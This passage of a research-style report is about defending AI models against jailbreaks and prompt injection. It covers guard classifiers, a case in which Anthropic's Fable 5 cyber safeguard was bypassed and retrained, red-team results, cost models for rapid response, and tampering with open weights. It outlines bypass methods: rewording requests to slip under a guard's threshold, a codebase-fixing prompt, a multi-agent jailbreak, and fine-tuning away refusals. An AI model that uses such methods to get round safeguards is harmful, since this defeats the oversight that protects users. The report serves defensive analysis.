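A guard trained with the full loop missed about half as many unsafe prompts as one trained on attacks made in advance. It also did better against types of attack left out of its training. As the pool grew from 50 strategies to 200, the success rate of these attacks fell from 54% to 26%. They succeeded 49% of the time against a guard trained on a fixed pool of 50. This is better evidence of generalisation than most guards have, though about a quarter of the unfamiliar attacks still succeeded. The attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guard trained on 50, so a guard that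 stopped updating would soon have fallen behind it.

### Choosing between the weights and a guard

*DARWIN* trains a guard rather than fine-tuning the chatbot, because fine-tuning can make a chatbot less useful and has to be repeated for each one. The paper reports that its attacker succeeded more than 92% of the time against the published models from two earlier projects that had trained the chatbot itself alongside an attacker. However, the guard had been trained on this attacker's attacks and those models had not, so the result is weak evidence about which kind of defence is better.

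Changes outside the model are generally faster to make. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google first responds to an urgent attack on Gemini in Gmail or Docs by changing settings, such as blocking a text pattern or restricting which tools the agent may use in sequence, because this takes effect sooner than retraining any model. Google then generates variants of the attack, retrains its classifiers, revises the prompts of its other defences and uses the new data to harden Gemini. OpenAI similarly keeps its rules on when an agent must ask for confirmation in the system message, partly so it can change them quickly. Sangfor can retrain its small guard model within a day, but OpenAI has not disclosed how long the Atlas update took.

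New weights also need much more testing. A guard only allows or blocks requests, so a developer can check it on harmful and harmless ones. A change to the model's weights can affect any answer it gives. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it again reported results on disallowed content, images, mental health, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Before the original release, it had GPT-5.6 rewrite the last answer in past conversations with GPT-5.5. From these rewritten answers, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and that bad answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Adversarial training may not have contributed to either change, but a test of prompt injection alone would have missed both.

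Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training makes models less capable. It made some small open models, such as Mistral-7B, far less useful, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind both report no noticeable loss of ability. One likely reason is that they mix the attacks into a much larger programme of ordinary training and reward the model for finishing the user's task. Google DeepMind's main evidence, though, is that Gemini 2.5 matched other top models on a public leaderboard, which does not show how it would have scored without adversarial training.

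A guard cannot make the model worse at writing or mathematics, but it can block legitimate work. OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity on GPT-5.6 Sol as on earlier models, and the company acknowledges that this inconveniences some honest users. In *DARWIN*, the guard allowed 80% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. That fell to 59% when the training data left out harmless examples in the same disguises as the attacks, and to 25% when it left out all harmless examples.

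A bad update to a guard is easier to undo than a bad update to the model. The developer can restore the old guard without changing the model, but restoring an old model also removes every other improvement in the new one, including protection against attacks that have since become public.

The main argument for changing the weights is that the protection stays with the model. A separate guard does nothing when someone turns it off, as happened with Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers on contractor traffic, or when a customer runs a published model without one. Prompt injection is another reason, because whether an action is correct can depend on who requested it. Forwarding an email is correct if the user asked for it but a leak if the instruction came from a stranger's message. A guard that checks only the email or only the action cannot distinguish these cases, whereas the agent has the whole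 task in its context. Shi and colleagues tried a guard that compares the user's request with the agent's response and ignores the untrusted text, but none of the classifiers they tested was reliable alone.

A developer who changes the model and its classifiers at the same time may not know which one is stopping the attacks. OpenAI therefore tests its models without the production classifiers to check that they behave well enough on their own. Google runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with each new defence on and then off, which shows how much that defence adds to the existing ones.

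## How Anthropic updated Claude Fable 5's safeguards after a bypass

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights, went to the public with safeguards meant to prevent its use for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Three days later, after researchers at Amazon found a way past the cyber safeguard, the US government restricted both versions and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a retrained safeguard. Much of the public information about the case comes from Anthropic.

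### Preparing for the launch

Fable 5 needed strong safeguards because its underlying model, Mythos 5, was far better at hacking than any model Anthropic had released to the public. Anthropic reports in its system card that Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials on a set of Firefox flaws, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

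The cyber guard combines a probe with a larger classifier, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Before release, Anthropic repeatedly added attacks from its own automated red teamers to the guard's training data, which is a form of adversarial training. When the guard blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model (Opus 4.8 at launch) usually answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

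Anthropic also widened the safety margin, a zone of probably harmless requests that the guard blocks anyway, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. Suppose a guard scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and the requests it must stop score 70 or more. If it blocks only from 70 up, an attacker can get an answer by rewording a request that scores 75 so that it scores 65. If it blocks everything from 40 up, that rewording fails, but the guard also blocks harmless requests that score between 40 and 70. A wide margin also means that some successful jailbreaks matter little, because someone who gets past the guard by lowering a request from 45 to 35 was probably asking for something harmless to begin with.

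Several groups attacked the cyber safeguards before the release. Some worked on Fable 5 itself and others on Opus 4.8 with very similar guards.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar guards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, and two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
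| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final guards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single exchanges, then for some steps of longer agent tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar guards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, and about five more looking for a universal jailbreak | An exploit for one Firefox flaw, some simpler tasks, and no universal jailbreak |
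| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar guards | About 20 hours | No success in getting ransomware written |

In its launch post, Anthropic said that its bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Participants spent most of those hours attacking Opus 4.8. Both models used the same larger classifier, but each model needs its own probe, so a weakness in Fable 5's probe could have gone unnoticed. Participants also had no programmatic access to automate their attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The automated attacker could do both and still failed on 95% of its tasks, though these were short and mostly simple.

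Anthropic expected the guards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak. The Trajectory Labs result is some evidence that updates slow attackers down, since an attack built for an earlier version of the guards took five days to adapt to the launch version. Anthropic also began storing all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including from business customers, to help it notice new attacks.

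### The Amazon report and the withdrawal

Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. In a June 12 statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This kind of bypass is hard to block because programmers make similar requests every day.

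That Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing both models under export controls. The order covered every location outside the United States and foreign nationals inside the country, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

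Fable 5 had been public for three days, so ordinary users had about that long to try the technique on it. Withdrawing the model ended this exposure before a fix was ready, but it also cut off every legitimate user.

The two sides disagree about the hours before the letter. According to We Got This Covered's summary of a POLITICO report, a senior White House official called export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security.

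### The repair and the return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but Anthropic considers that information too vague to help an attacker.

The repair also made the guard flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not published a figure for this increase, so outsiders cannot judge how much usefulness it gave up for the extra protection. Some loss of usefulness was likely because the technique closely resembles ordinary programming work.

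The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Retrained guards did worse on altered attacks in Peng and colleagues' experiments, and Anthropic's new classifier may too. Anthropic's announcement gives no results for reworded versions of the Amazon technique or for attackers who adapt to the new classifier.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, also tested the safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both the old and new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Because this assessment includes the version that Amazon's researchers had already bypassed, it does not show how much the update improved the safeguards.

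The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back the next day. On June 26, the government had already let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Mythos 5 runs without Fable 5's cyber guard, so that decision can hardly have depended on retraining the guard, and the length of the outage should not be taken as the time needed for a repair. As conditions for ending the controls, Anthropic also promised to search for and deal with security problems, to contribute to standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

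Anthropic retrained and tested a production guard in less than three weeks. It may have needed much less time, but it has not said on which day the guard was ready. Sangfor can retrain its guard within a day, though that guard is small and needs no government approval.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks. It also began setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak. It will share new safeguards with the government so that officials can test them independently. These changes should speed up the response to reported attacks, but they do less about unreported ones, which Anthropic relies on its monitoring to detect.

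### How dangerous the bypass was

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got past the guard. They disagree about what the researchers gained by it.

Anthropic gave the same problems to less capable models. Several, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only entered the safety margin and had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos-class models.

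Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made a similar argument to the White House before the order, but officials held that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. According to POLITICO, a senior official also said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. That is compatible with Anthropic's view, because the agency could have confirmed that the technique worked without showing that weaker models would have failed. Another senior official, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's response to the problem and its unwillingness to address the government's concerns. If so, the order was partly a judgment about Anthropic's conduct, which cannot be rebutted by comparing models.

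The government's technical case is hard to assess. During the suspension, the law and policy journal Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. S&P Global reported that Kessler, a Commerce Department official, later answered questions about the order at a congressional hearing but would neither confirm nor deny a report about the role of Amazon's chief executive.

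Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have found. If the same prompt worked on any codebase, an attacker could have used Fable 5 on harder targets, where it outperforms weaker models by a much wider margin. Anthropic's announcement does not describe a direct test of this. Such a test would use the technique on programs with flaws that Mythos 5 can find but weaker models cannot, and count how many of those flaws Fable 5 reveals.

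The exploit code also does not fit well with Anthropic's description of the bypass. In July, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber guard should block. The list classes finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk, and the guard blocks much of this only as part of the safety margin. It classes developing exploits as high-risk, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. By that standard, the guard failed to block something it was meant to block, even if the code gave an attacker nothing new.

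If Anthropic is right about the severity, the repair made little difference to attackers who wanted those particular results, because a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. The repair matters more if attackers could have extended the technique to flaws that only the stronger model can find.

### Other researchers' claims

Shortly after the launch, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 with a multi-agent method, and posted answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic objected to the examples and disputed what they could prove. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company says the method coaxes the model into continuing after it has refused, but the separate guards keep working. This argument is reasonable for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where Anthropic relies on dedicated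 guards. It is less reassuring for harms prevented mainly by the model's own refusals, since Anthropic accepts that nearly all language models can be coaxed past a refusal.

The bug-bounty programme 0DIN tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and 11 worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The improvement is probably real, but the suspension cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum. Tests with new attacks were less favourable. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that both models resisted most automated attacks and stopped nearly all fixed disguises, but that most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive.

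When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for it, but claims of unfixed bypasses have continued. In July, a security researcher working with people from SEI CERT, a US software-security centre, described several ways around the protections in Anthropic's chatbots. In December, the researcher said Anthropic was not answering emails about them, and iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that a jailbreak still worked. If the claim is correct, a known attack went unfixed for more than four months, while Anthropic dealt with Amazon's in under three weeks.

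The claim concerns Anthropic's chatbots in general, so it is not clear evidence that Fable 5's cyber guard failed again. It is also consistent with the company's September statement that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1. A minor jailbreak may go unfixed because the developer has more serious ones to fix. The contrast still suggests that the speed of the June repair depended partly on who reported the problem and how the government responded.

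### Loosening the biology guard

Anthropic repaired the cyber safeguard by making it stricter. In August, it used the same kind of update to loosen the biology safeguard, which had blocked nearly all biology questions when Fable 5 launched. At launch, more than 95% of all sessions involved no fallback to the weaker model, but anyone who worked in biology or had a medical question was likely to get an answer from that model.

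Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company began with a broad guard. Harmful and beneficial research can look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, from parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. Building a guard that can distinguish such cases takes repeated testing, and Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months. Starting with the broad guard let people use the model in the meantime for everything the guard didn't block.

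Anthropic rewrote the guard's rules to describe permitted uses in more detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the guard. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and gives clinicians more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional researchers gained much less.

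The lower fallback rate does not measure how many harmful requests, including disguised ones, now get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new guard still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, but it published no figures. Anthropic describes both a guard that tells similar requests apart more accurately and a decision to permit more, but it is unclear how much each contributed to the 85%.

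The biology update arrived 59 days after launch, about five weeks after the cyber repair. It may have come later partly because loosening a safeguard safely requires checking a wide range of requests, while the cyber repair had one reported technique to block. Anthropic also had more incentive to act quickly on the cyber bypass, which had taken the whole model offline, whereas biology users who triggered a fallback still got an answer from Opus.

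A guard can become more cautious and more accurate at the same time. Anthropic chose a wider cyber safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, yet it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The guard still triggers more often than the one on Opus 5. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the guard was not meant to block that use, so the guard may still refuse a lot of borderline security work.

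## How to divide effort between training before release and adapting after it

Anthropic tested Fable 5's guards heavily before launch and still had to retrain one of them within a month. Like Anthropic, other developers have to decide how to divide a limited budget between preventing attacks and making repairs. The best division depends on a few quantities that a developer can estimate at least roughly.

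### Estimating the harm from attacks that get through

The model below is this reference's own, and it is deliberately simple. The expected harm per month is

H = N · m · u · h · W + N · m · u · h · r · L

where:
- N is the number of new attack classes that appear each month.
- m is the share of them that training before release fails to stop.
- u is the number of harmful uses of each class per day.
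- h is the harm per use.
- W is the exposure window in days, made up of the time to detect the attack and the time to repair the defence.
- r is the share of the original uses that still succeed after the fix.
- L is the number of days for which attackers keep trying after the fix.

The first product is the harm before the fix, and the second is the harm after it. Training before release lowers m. Better monitoring and faster repair shorten W, and a repair that covers more variants of the attack lowers r.

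Suppose 30 new classes of attack appear each month, training stops three quarters of them, and attackers use each class ten times a day. That leaves 7.5 classes a month, which matches the rate at Sangfor, where 15 threats got past the guard in two months. Sangfor's manual repairs took 40 to 90 hours and its automated ones take 16 to 24, so 65 and 20 hours are reasonable round figures. The table leaves out harm after the fix.

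| Time to detect | Time to repair | Exposure window | Harmful uses per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 hours | 65 hours | 203 |
| None | 20 hours | 20 hours | 63 |
| 72 hours | 65 hours | 137 hours | 428 |
| 72 hours | 20 hours | 92 hours | 288 |

Automation saves 45 hours, which shortens the window by 69% if detection is immediate but by only 33% if detection takes 72 hours.

A delay of 72 hours is plausible, because Sangfor's automatic search waits for 30 similar conversations, which takes at least three days at ten uses a day. Under a rule like that, attackers get 30 uses before detection, however long they take. Over 7.5 classes, that makes 225 uses a month, so most of the 288 uses in the last row happen before anyone starts a repair.

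Faster repair is worth more when an attack is spreading. If its use doubles every day, most of the harm comes at the end of the window, and shortening the window from 137 hours to 92 prevents about 74% of the uses, compared with 33% if use were constant. If each use does the same harm, a jailbreak posted on a popular forum is therefore more urgent to fix than one a small group keeps to itself.

The harm after the fix can be as large as the harm before it. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, the best repair cut attackers' success rate to 0.4% of its original level on the observed strategies and 6.4% on unseen variants. If attackers keep trying at the same pace for 60 days, a 0.4% rate does as much harm as 6 more hours of full exposure, and a 6.4% rate as much as 92 more hours. If they all switch to unseen variants, the total in the last row of the table doubles.

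In that case, halving the repair time would reduce total harm by only 5%, halving the detection time by 20%, and halving the leftover success rate by 25%. Halving m, the share of attacks that training misses, would reduce total harm by 50%, because an attack that never works does no harm at any later stage.

This is a strong argument for training before release, but halving m may be the most expensive of the four, because training often generalizes poorly to unfamiliar attacks and extra compute brings diminishing returns. Additional money might be better spent on a bug bounty that brings in reports a day sooner.

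### When repairs cannot keep up

In the calculation so far, work on each repair begins as soon as someone detects the attack. But Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's manual process could handle only three or four new threats a month. With 7.5 arriving each month, the backlog would grow by about four.

After six months, 24 threats would be waiting for repair. At ten uses a day each, they would account for 7,200 harmful uses over the next month, 25 times the 288 in the table. A new threat would wait about seven months before its repair began, so it would hardly matter whether the repair took 65 hours or 20.

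The main benefit of automation here is therefore its capacity. Even if Sangfor runs repairs one at a time, 7.5 repairs at 20 hours each take 150 hours, or about a fifth of a month.

Training before release also shortens the queue. If it stopped seven eighths of the 30 new classes each month instead of three quarters, 3.75 would get through, and the manual team could just about keep up.

A real backlog would probably do less damage than this, because staff would repair the worst threats first. The manual team might also have noticed fewer than 7.5 threats a month, which would have shortened its queue but left the unnoticed attacks working.

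### When a developer can rely on response

Peng and colleagues set out three main conditions for relying on rapid response:

- **Timely discovery.** The developer has to learn of a jailbreak before malicious users exploit it. This is more likely if most of the people who find jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to the attackers'.
- **Timely repair.** The developer needs procedures for building, testing and releasing a fix quickly.
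- **Low stakes.** Each failure has to do little harm, so that the fix arrives before much damage has built up.

A developer can get better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities through bounties, monitoring and automation. It has much less control over the stakes, which depend on what attackers want and on whether they need one answer or weeks of access to a jailbroken system.

**A chatbot that produces insults** meets all three conditions. People who get a company's chatbot to swear often post the result, so the developer soon learns of the failure. A single insult does little harm, especially to a user who requested it. The developer can give the model ordinary refusal training, release it and fix failures as they appear. It should not overreact, since a strict guard would also block novelists and people who want help answering an abusive message.

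**An agent that can send money** only partly meets the conditions. The likely attack is a prompt injection that harms the user, who will complain after noticing the loss. But the user may not notice until the next bank statement, and one payment could empty an account.

The developer can also reduce the losses from a successful attack. If an injection succeeds against 50 users a day and each loses $5,000, the losses over a 92-hour window are about $958,000. If the agent may send no more than $200 per user without confirmation, they fall to about $38,000. The developer could also hold payments to new recipients for 72 hours. If it detects the attack within that time, it can cancel every fraudulent payment that the hold covers, including the first. Both measures inconvenience honest users, who will sometimes need to pay a new recipient immediately.

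Such an agent still needs adversarial training, because attackers can try many times and eventually succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work. With training and payment limits in place, the developer can reasonably use rapid response for the attacks that remain.

**Help with a biological weapon** is a poor case for relying on adaptation after release, because the stakes are high and developers probably wouldn't discover the jailbreak in time. Someone who wants such help has a strong reason to keep a working jailbreak secret and may need only a few exchanges, and a later fix can't take back an answer they have already read.

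Average harm per month is also a poor guide here, because a very small chance of mass death can have the same average as a steady stream of minor harms. A developer may prefer to cap the chance of even one successful attack and do whatever is needed to stay below that cap. That means doing most of the work before release, with thorough red teaming and guards that stop an answer before the user sees it.

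Response still has some value in this case because it can block jailbreaks that researchers report, and monitoring might interrupt a weapon project that needs many answers over several weeks. Nobody knows how often that would be the case, and Peng and colleagues call for more research into how misuse happens. As a last resort, the developer can switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

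### Models that people have already downloaded

A developer can repair only a system that it still controls. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can keep the old version, remove any guard that came with it, and retrain it to stop refusing.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusal training survives such changes. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. They scored each tampered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. Tampering can ruin a model, so they considered only versions that kept at least 90% of the original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

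For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. The defended models included one with latent adversarial training and one with Circuit Breakers, both of which developers can use against jailbreak prompts. Most tests used models with up to 8 billion weights, but smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model got about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the original. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the rest came from wrong answers, so honest users would get a much less accurate model in return for a small gain in safety.

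Defences did better against milder tampering. When the attacker was limited to 64 training steps and only 2% of the training data was harmful, a defence called Booster cut the score for one model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.56 to 0.07. That might help a company whose own data happens to contain a few harmful examples, but it would not stop someone determined to remove the safeguards.

Leaving dangerous material out of a model's pretraining data has worked better, since tampering cannot bring back knowledge that the model never had. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, as measured by a proxy test for knowledge of biological threats. Further training on harmless text did not weaken the protection either. However, an attacker could still supply the missing documents in a prompt. Filtering also works better against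 misuse that requires specialised knowledge than against insults or fraud, which need little more than ordinary language.

### Whether people install safer versions

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a more robust version, but users have to switch to it themselves. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of open-source projects that use downloaded models. Projects changed their models in 14.4% of 2,814 comparisons, and their ordinary software libraries in 38.1%. Nearly 89% of the individual model changes were additions, and projects replaced an old model with a new one in only 25 comparisons.

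These projects used many kinds of model besides language models, and few of the changes concerned safety. The researchers also tracked models by name, so they would have missed a safer version published under the old name. Even so, projects that add models and rarely remove any are likely to keep old weaknesses.

Download figures also suggest that old models stay in use. AI World counts more than 500 million downloads in 2025 of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which Meta released in 2024. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Llama models are still by far the most downloaded Western models, even though Meta no longer updates or supports them. theCUBE Research finds that downloads are concentrated in older, stable models that companies have already built into their products.

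Downloads are only a rough measure of use. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that automated software tests download the same model repeatedly, which inflates the count. A company can also download a model once and run it for years, and the count doesn't include the people who use that copy.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study done with the internet-scanning company Censys, looked more directly at the copies in use. It found about 175,000 machines in 130 countries that ran models through a program called Ollama and were open to the internet. Nearly half offered models that could use tools, for example to run code. At least 201 used a standard prompt that removes safety guardrails. The average number of models per machine rose from three to four during the study, so these owners also seem to add new models without deleting old ones. No central provider monitors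 the machines or can switch them off.

In the exposure model, the window for a copy that nobody updates lasts as long as the copy is in use. Suppose 90% of users install a fix within 92 hours of an attack's first use, and the other 10% keep the old version for two years. The average window is then about 76 days, 20 times as long as if everyone had installed the fix within 92 hours.

Even this is too optimistic for jailbreaks, because the attacker can choose to keep an old copy. Updates help more against prompt injection, because the person running the model is the potential victim and wants the protection. The developer of an open-weight model should therefore do nearly all its work against jailbreaks before publication. If the developer cannot make a dangerous ability safe by then, it has to consider keeping the weights private.

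### Who pays for each defence

The developer decides how to divide the effort, but other people bear many of the costs.

| Cost | Training before release | Adapting after release | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | High for a large model, low for a small guard | Low for each guard update, but it recurs | The developer, and customers through prices |
| Staff | Red teamers, mostly for a limited period | People to watch reports, confirm threats and approve releases for as long as the product runs | The developer |
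| Latency | None from new weights, some from a guard | Stored examples and extra checks lengthen each request | All users |
| Privacy | Little, because developers can generate the attacks | The developer stores and reads conversations | All users, nearly all of them honest |
| Blocked requests | A wide safety margin blocks harmless requests from the first day | A hurried repair can block more | Honest users whose work resembles misuse |

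Sangfor's figures show that updating a small guard can take little computing and staff time. At 7.5 threats a month, its normal rounds would need about 360 chip-hours for training and 15 hours of staff time. The total is higher because it also includes generating the data, any reinforcement learning, the release review and looking for attacks. A bank that buys Sangfor's guard shares these costs with the other customers, so a small company can have post-release adaptation without its own security team.

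Screening only the user's input, as Peng and colleagues did, adds little delay, but any slower review of the output then happens after the user has the answer. This tradeoff is worth making when the model might produce insults, but not when it might help with weapons.

Adaptation after release reduces users' privacy, which is easy to overlook because budgets don't include it. Somebody has to examine real conversations, and these may be shared more widely than users expect. For example, Ming and colleagues built test sets for six threats mostly from live customer traffic, then published them for other researchers. Training before release can rely on generated attacks, so a developer that promises not to keep conversations has to do more of its work before release.

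A repair can block more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmless requests a day, and a repair that stops ten harmful uses a day raises the guard's false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points, so that it blocks 100 more harmless requests a day. The repair is worthwhile only if a harmful use does more than ten times as much damage as a blocked request, which is probably true of fraud but probably not of swearing. Repairs also become less worthwhile over time, because attackers switch to other methods while the guard continues to block honest users. A developer should therefore review old repairs and loosen any that it no longer needs.

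### Choosing where to put the next unit of effort

When a developer is in several of these situations at once, the stakes and its control over the weights should matter more than how quickly it can make repairs.

| Situation | Where most of the effort should go | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted chatbot whose failures are embarrassing but minor | Monitoring and quick repair | Ordinary refusal training, and a check on false positives after each repair |
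| A hosted agent that can move money or private data | Adversarial training against prompt injection, with limits on what the agent can do unconfirmed | A delay on risky actions, long enough to detect an attack and cancel them |
| A hosted model that could help someone build a biological weapon | Red teaming and strict guards before release | Fast repair of reported jailbreaks, and a plan for switching the model off |
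| A model with downloadable weights | Work before publication, including filtering the training data | Updated versions for honest users, mainly against prompt injection |
| Detection takes much longer than repair | Bounties, customer reports and searches of stored conversations | A lower threshold for asking staff to look at a suspicious group |
| Threats arrive faster than staff can repair them | Automated repair, or broader training so that fewer get through | A severity ranking, so that the worst threats go first |
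| Repairs stop the original attack but not its variants | More varied training data for each repair | An adaptive attacker to test the new defence before release |
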